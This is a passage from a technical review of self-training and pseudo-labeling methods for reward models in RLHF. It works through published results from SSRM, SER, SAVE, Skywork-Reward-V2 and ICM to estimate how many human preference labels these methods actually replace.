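The correction helped much less when the model labeled its own data, raising PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.05 points over ordinary DPO. Pham and colleagues point out that self-training breaks the assumption that the labeling model has not seen the human-labeled pairs. A model that has memorized those pairs agrees with every human label, so the estimated error is zero even if a fifth of the labels it gives the pool are wrong.

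A developer could avoid this by training the labeling model on half the human labels and using the other half for the correction. The formula would work with a reward model's pairwise loss. If there are few human labels, though, splitting them makes the labeling model weaker.

### Fresh responses from the current model

Reinforcement learning changes the language model, so its responses gradually become unlike the ones the reward model was trained on. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by retraining the reward model on the language model's newest responses. The method, SAVE, uses no new human labels and starts from an already trained 3-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

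SAVE adds a small layer to the reward model that predicts the average score of the language model's responses to a prompt. The language model writes 16 responses. SAVE labels those that score above the prediction good and those below it bad, and training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. At first, SAVE leaves out responses that score within 1.1 points of the prediction. This margin shrinks to zero by the middle of training, after which SAVE uses every response.

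The table shows average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks, using responses from two different language models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| SAVE with the language model frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring responses paired | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Actual average instead of predicted average | 69.0 | 68.6 |

Updating the language model added only 0.3 to 0.8 points over keeping it frozen. Further training on existing preference data, without new responses, reached 76.4. With responses from Qwen2.5-3B, SAVE lowered accuracy on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, from 68.4% to 67.5%. The improved reward model helped train a better language model, with Qwen3-4B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rising from 51.7% to 54.2%. However, a language model was the judge, and the researchers did no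 human study.

The last row of the table is a clear case of self-labeling damaging a reward model. Using the actual average of the 16 scores as the cutoff always puts some responses above it and others below, even if all are equally good, so the model learns differences that do not exist.

Wang, Wu and colleagues give an example in which using the predicted average avoids labeling one of two correct responses as bad. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt were both correct, with scores of 7.72 and 7.47. Both counted as good because they were above the predicted average of 5.38. But the actual average must lie between the two scores, so the prediction was at least two points too low. An accurate prediction would have put one response above the average and the other below it. The margin would then have excluded both early in training, but not in the second half.

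The researchers also argue theoretically that reinforcement learning produces useful training data because it leads the language model toward responses the reward model misjudges. Their proof assumes this effect and shows that, under further conditions, such responses increase the reward model's loss, but it does not show that the reward model labels them correctly. If the reward model overvalues length and the language model starts writing longer answers, SAVE may count the longest ones as good. It is therefore better to have people label pairs of fresh responses than to rely on pseudo-labels alone, since people can correct the errors that reinforcement learning has begun to exploit.

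## How much human preference data self-training replaces

Two numbers describe how much labeling self-training saves. Gap recovered is the gain from self-training divided by the gain from labeling the whole pool by hand:

gap recovered = (self-training − seed only) / (all labels − seed only),

where each term is an accuracy on the same test. Label equivalence is the number of human labels that ordinary training would need to reach the accuracy that self-training reached. Dividing it by the size of the seed set gives the saving.

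A self-training method that recovers 90% of the accuracy gap between a reward model trained on a small set of human labels and one trained on the full set may replace far fewer than 90% of the labels. The first labels usually raise accuracy much more than later ones, so closing the last tenth of the gap can take most of the labels.

### The saving in SSRM

In SSRM, Llama3-8B scored 68.83% on RewardBench when trained on 43,750 labels, one-sixteenth of the full set. Self-training raised the score to 84.19%, compared with 86.21% for training on all 700,000 labels. Self-training therefore recovered 88% of the gap (15.36 of 17.38 points), but this result does not show that one-sixteenth of the labels is enough to match training on the full set.

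He and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B in the ordinary way on 175,000 labels, which allows a better estimate.

| Human labels | Accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 43,750 | 68.83% |
| 175,000 | 83.72% |
| 700,000 | 86.21% |

The self-trained model's 84.19% is 0.47 points above the middle row, and the bottom row is 2.49 points above it. Self-training therefore got 18.9% of the way from the middle row to the bottom one. Converting this into a number of labels requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. If every doubling of the labels between 175,000 and 700,000 adds the same number of points, then

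label equivalence = 175,000 × 4^0.189 ≈ 227,000,

which is 5.2 times the seed set. If every single label adds the same amount instead, the result is 274,000 labels, or 6.3 times the seed set.

The first assumption is more realistic, but even 227,000 labels is probably too high an estimate. Doubling the number of labels added about 7.4 points below 175,000 labels and only 1.2 points above that. If the gains also shrink within the upper range, ordinary training would reach 84.19% between 175,000 and 227,000 labels. The demonstrated saving is therefore about four- to fivefold.

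The self-trained model and the one trained on 175,000 labels also had similar scores in each category. Both scored 59.21% on difficult chat, and they were within 1.4 points of each other on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning.

The estimate is still quite uncertain, because a score of 84% on 2,985 pairs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The saving would be 3.9-fold if the true score were one standard error lower, and nearly eightfold if it were one standard error higher. The range is lopsided because accuracy rises so slowly above 175,000 labels that a small gain takes many more labels.

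Gemma-2B started from 175,000 labels and recovered 76% of the gap. If each doubling of the labels brings an equal gain, that result is equivalent to using about 500,000 labels, 2.9 times the number it started from. This estimate is weaker than the one for Llama3-8B because there is no ordinary result between 175,000 and 700,000 labels to check it against. Without the middle row of the table, the same calculation for Llama3-8B would have given a ratio of 11.6, more than twice the estimate that uses that row.

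He and colleagues also varied the labeled share of Gemma-2B's data from one-sixteenth to all of it, with one round of self-training each time. Accuracy rose with the number of labels, and with half the data labeled it nearly matched full labeling, a reduction in labels of at most about half. They did not plot ordinary training at the same shares, so the test doesn't show how much the pseudo-labels contributed. The single-round results also understate what the method can do, since with a quarter of the labels, one round recovered only 22% of the gap and three rounds recovered 76%.

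### Counting the labels behind SER

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* claims that its method, SER, uses only 15% of the human labels and performs about as well as training on all of them. That 15% doesn't count the human preference data used before any reward model was trained, when the researchers trained each language model to imitate responses that people had preferred.

They used 30% of each dataset for this stage, 65% for the reward model and 5% for reinforcement learning. According to their description of the split, the seed set was 15% of the reward model's share. The proportion of the dataset in which human choices had informed the model was therefore

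0.30 + 0.15 × 0.65 = 0.3975,

or about 40%. By the same count, the model trained on "all labels" used 95%. The saving falls from 6.7-fold to 2.4-fold. Elsewhere, the researchers describe the seed set as 15% of the entire dataset, which would raise the total to 45%.

The 15% figure is still a fair basis for comparing the two reward models, since both started from the same imitation-trained language model. Imitating a preferred response also teaches a model less about preferences than a comparison does, because the model isn't trained on the rejected response. But a developer who had only the 15% would need good example responses from another source to reproduce the procedure. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF has about 118,000 pairs, of which the imitation stage would use about 35,000 and the seed set 11,500.

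On HH-RLHF, SER recovered 86% of the gap between training on 15% of the human labels and training on all of them for Llama3-8B, 93% for Llama2-13B and 101% for Mistral-7B. The researchers did not report ordinary training on any share between 15% and 100%, so it is hard to estimate how many labels SER replaces. If each doubling of the labels brings the same gain, Llama3-8B's result matches ordinary training on about 77% of them, a fivefold saving in reward model labels. The SSRM example shows that an estimate from the two endpoints alone can be far too high.

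On Stack Overflow, Llama3-8B scored 69% with either the seed set or every label, so the gap is zero and gap recovered is undefined. Ordinary training on the seed set had made the other 85% of the labels unnecessary before self-training began. The dataset has more than three million pairs, so even the seed set would contain roughly 290,000 labels. SER then added 1.8 points. This may be a real improvement, but it can't be counted as replacing human labels, because the omitted labels had no measurable effect.

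### What SER's labels cost

The researchers also compared the cost of several ways of labeling HH-RLHF. They assumed that an annotator reads 304 words per comparison and charges $0.11 per 50 words, or about $0.67 per label. The table gives the total cost divided by the number of pairs, including pairs that no person labeled.

| Labels | Cost per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All human | $0.668 | 70.45% |
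| 15% human, plus SER | $0.100 | 68.56% |
| 15% from GPT-4o, plus SER | $0.002 | 67.64% |
| 60% human, plus SER | $0.402 | 71.83% |

The drop from $0.668 to $0.100 mostly reflects the size of the seed set, since running the reward model over the pool costs only about a hundredth of a cent per pair in each round. The two models also differ in accuracy by 1.9 points, so the table does not show the cost of reaching the same accuracy. It also omits the human choices used in the imitation stage.

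Replacing the human seed labels with GPT-4o labels cut the cost by a factor of 50 and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o labels cost $0.0135 per pair. At that price, labeling the entire pool with GPT-4o would cost about a seventh as much as SER with human seeds, but they did not report how accurate a reward model trained on those labels would be.

With 60% of the human labels, SER beat a reward model trained on all of them by 1.4 points. The extra rounds of training may explain this, or the pseudo-labels may have been more consistent than the human labels they replaced, since annotators often disagree on this dataset. A reward model trained in the ordinary way on 60% of the labels would have helped separate SER's contribution from that of the extra labels.

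### Why the saving may be smaller in practice

Some of the labels in these experiments came from AI rather than people. GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, which is one of SER's four datasets and one of the eight in SSRM's mixture, so some of the labels these methods save are cheap AI labels, as with SSPO's 1% result. One model's preferences may also be easier to learn from a small sample than those of many annotators.

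The pool and the seed set also came from the same datasets, and a developer's own pool may match its seed set less well. In the PerSPL experiment described earlier, the gain from self-training fell by about four-fifths when unfamiliar language models had written the whole pool. If Llama3-8B's gain in SSRM shrank in the same proportion, it would be about three points, and its label equivalence would be about 59,000, only 1.3 times the seed set. The two methods are too different for this to be a forecast, but it shows how sensitive the number of labels saved is to how well the pool matches the seed set.

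Published savings also leave out the labels needed to set thresholds and check for drift. Suppose self-training from 2,000 labels matches ordinary training on 10,000, a fivefold saving. If self-training needs 1,000 more of these labels than ordinary training does, the saving falls to 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3-fold. The same 1,000 labels would add only about 2% to SSRM's seed set of 43,750.

### Equal scores, different reward models

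Label equivalence treats two reward models with the same accuracy as interchangeable, but they may have learned different preferences. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using models that evaluate descriptions of images.

Two small scoring layers were trained on top of the same frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Each training pair consisted of a real caption and an altered copy, which might describe a red fence as blue. The model CLIP measured how much each alteration weakened the match between caption and image. One scoring layer learned from the quarter of pairs where the match weakened most, and the other from the quarter where it weakened least.

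| Test | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| Judging hallucinations | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Judging reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two layers practically tied on Multimodal RewardBench, so calculating label equivalence from that result would give both the same value. On another benchmark, one layer was 6.4 points better at detecting descriptions of things that were not in the image, while the other was 6.6 points better at reasoning.

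Li, Fan and colleagues also found that a better benchmark score does not guarantee better choices in use. They retrained a scoring layer on pairs of outputs from the model whose outputs it would score. In each pair, one output had passed an automatic check and the other had failed. About 70% of the pairs were right and wrong answers to questions, and the others included captions checked for mentions of objects that were not in the image. Using this layer to choose among 16 captions reduced the hallucination rate by 5.1 points compared with the model's default captions. But the layer's benchmark accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two layers trained on altered captions.

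*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. SSRM's estimate of how many human labels self-training replaces for Llama3-8B depends on score differences within that range, so a different benchmark could give a different estimate.

### Spending human labels on checking

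The Skywork researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them containing text written by language models. They used a small amount of careful human work to clean the labels and kept 26 million pairs.

In the first stage, the dataset grew from 80,000 preference pairs to just under a million over eight rounds. People labeled a "gold" set used for checking, and language models labeled a "silver" set used for training.

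1. Train a reward model on the silver set and test it on the gold set.
2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs that no one has checked. Take eight if the reward model chose the wrong response. Otherwise take 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability it gave to the right one.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt, and combine their votes.
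4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new machine labels to the silver set.

Step 2 directs the labeling toward the reward model's mistakes. A pair the model judged correctly with p = 0.9 adds one similar pair, while a pair it got wrong adds eight. A confidence threshold on pseudo-labels has nearly the opposite effect.

The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and used it as a second filter. A label passed this filter if both the separate model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with it. About five million pairs passed without further labeling.

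This resembles self-training, but the reward model mostly confirms or rejects labels that already exist. A threshold of 0.5 would be far too low for a model's own pseudo-labels, since all of them would pass. It makes sense here because the existing label is a second source of evidence.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Fewer than 1.1 million pairs went through the seed and first stages, so the number people checked was at most about 4% of the 26 million in the final training set. This ratio doesn't measure how much human labeling self-training replaced, because no one trained a comparable model on 26 million human labels.

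In smaller experiments, human filtering of new pairs in the first round raised the average score by 2.3 points, while filtering with language models alone raised it by 0.1. Adding similar human-labeled examples to the language models' prompts improved their filtering by 0.9 points. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional unfiltered pairs did not beat the seed model, while training on about 290,000 filtered pairs beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

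The quality of each human label also mattered. The researchers gave annotators three levels of support and trained a reward model on each set of labels.

| Annotators' support | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 |
| Plus notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The best-supported labels improved the score eight times as much as the basic ones. Estimates of label equivalence assume that human labels are all worth about the same, but here a better labeling procedure may have helped more than many additional labels would have. A developer choosing between self-training and more annotation should therefore also consider spending more on each label. The Skywork researchers say that fully automatic filtering did not give satisfactory results, though they could not afford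 to test the strongest reasoning models of the time.

### Training without human preference labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the seed set altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts from a pretrained language model that has had no training on instructions or preferences. It looks for a set of labels that fit together according to that model. The score of a set of labels is

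α × sum of log P(each label | its pair and all the other labeled pairs) − number of contradictions.

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others. For example, labels that consistently favor accurate answers predict one another better than labels that favor accurate answers in some pairs and inaccurate ones in others. The second part penalizes contradictory labels, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A." Without this penalty, the search on preference pairs almost always ended with the same label on every example. α sets the balance between the two parts and starts at 50.

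Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds up the set one label at a time.

1. Give random labels to eight examples.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T gradually decreases from 10.

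Step 4 lets the search escape a bad start. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at first, but only about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 preference pairs from Alpaca, a collection of user requests with two responses each. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels and 65.2% for GPT-4o's labels. Part of ICM's advantage may reflect noise in the human training labels, which each came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four. The test also required 3,732 human judgments, four for each of 933 pairs, which is more than the number of human labels ICM replaced.

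The researchers then tried a variant of the method on a commercial model. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labeled which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 pairs. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, possibly because the human labels were especially good in those areas.

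A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus judged the answers in this comparison, and no people rated them. This reward model may share some preferences with the pretrained Claude model that made the labels. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model trained without human preference labels can be useful in a realistic setting, but it doesn't show that people would find the two assistants equally good.

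ICM can find only standards that the language model already associates with the question. Wen and colleagues showed this with an artificial preference for poems that mention the sun. When they asked the model only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. A few human labels could have revealed this preference.

When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, performance was substantially worse. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that errors which follow a model's own predictions do more harm than random ones. However, ICM's labels served as examples in a prompt, where consistency may help the model recognize a concept it already knows, while Tan and colleagues used theirs as rewards during reinforcement learning.

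Human influence remains even without preference labels, because the pretrained model learned from text that people wrote. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and repeated pseudo-labeling as related ways of finding behavior that is jointly probable under a model. It classifies the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the labeling step uses no labels. Wen and colleagues expect people will still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

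### Estimating the saving on one's own data

A developer can estimate the saving by comparing self-training with ordinary training on several amounts of data.

1. Set aside human-labeled audit pairs that resemble the responses the reward model will judge. Use separate labeled pairs to choose the threshold and other settings.
2. Train ordinary reward models on increasing numbers of labels, doubling each time. Repeat each size with different random samples.
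3. Run self-training from one of the smaller sets, using the pool that the finished system would use.
4. Find the two ordinary results on either side of the self-trained model's accuracy and interpolate between them, assuming equal gains per doubling.
5. Divide by all the human labels that self-training used, including any extra ones for settings and audits.
6. Repeat the calculation for each important category, such as safety or pairs in which the shorter response is better.

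Suppose ordinary training gives these results.

| Human labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 69% |
| 8,000 | 71% |

If self-training from 2,000 labels reaches 70%, it is halfway between the last two rows. Its label equivalence is then 4,000 × 2^0.5, or about 5,700 labels, which is 2.8 times the seed set. If settings and audits required another 1,000 labels, the saving falls to 5,700/3,000, or 1.9-fold.

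This result is uncertain because a score of 70% on 2,000 audit pairs has a standard error of about one point. The label equivalence would be 4,000 if the true score were 69% and 8,000 if it were 71%. Repeating the training runs shows how much the results vary with the choice of labels, but only a larger audit set reduces the error from the audit itself.

The developer should include two other models in the comparison. One is trained to generate the unlabeled responses and then trained on the same seed set, which shows how much of the gain comes from the extra text. The other is trained on an outside model's labels for the whole pool. If it does as well as the self-trained model, the cheaper method is the better choice.

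The full procedure takes more labels than it saves in this example, so it makes sense mainly for developers who expect to buy labels repeatedly. A simpler test needs no extra training labels. Once a developer's label count has doubled through normal work, say from 2,000 to 4,000, they can self-train from the older 2,000 and compare the result with ordinary training on all 4,000. If self-training does worse, it saves fewer than half of the 4,000 labels. The test is worth repeating as the dataset grows, because the value of both human labels and pseudo-labels can change.
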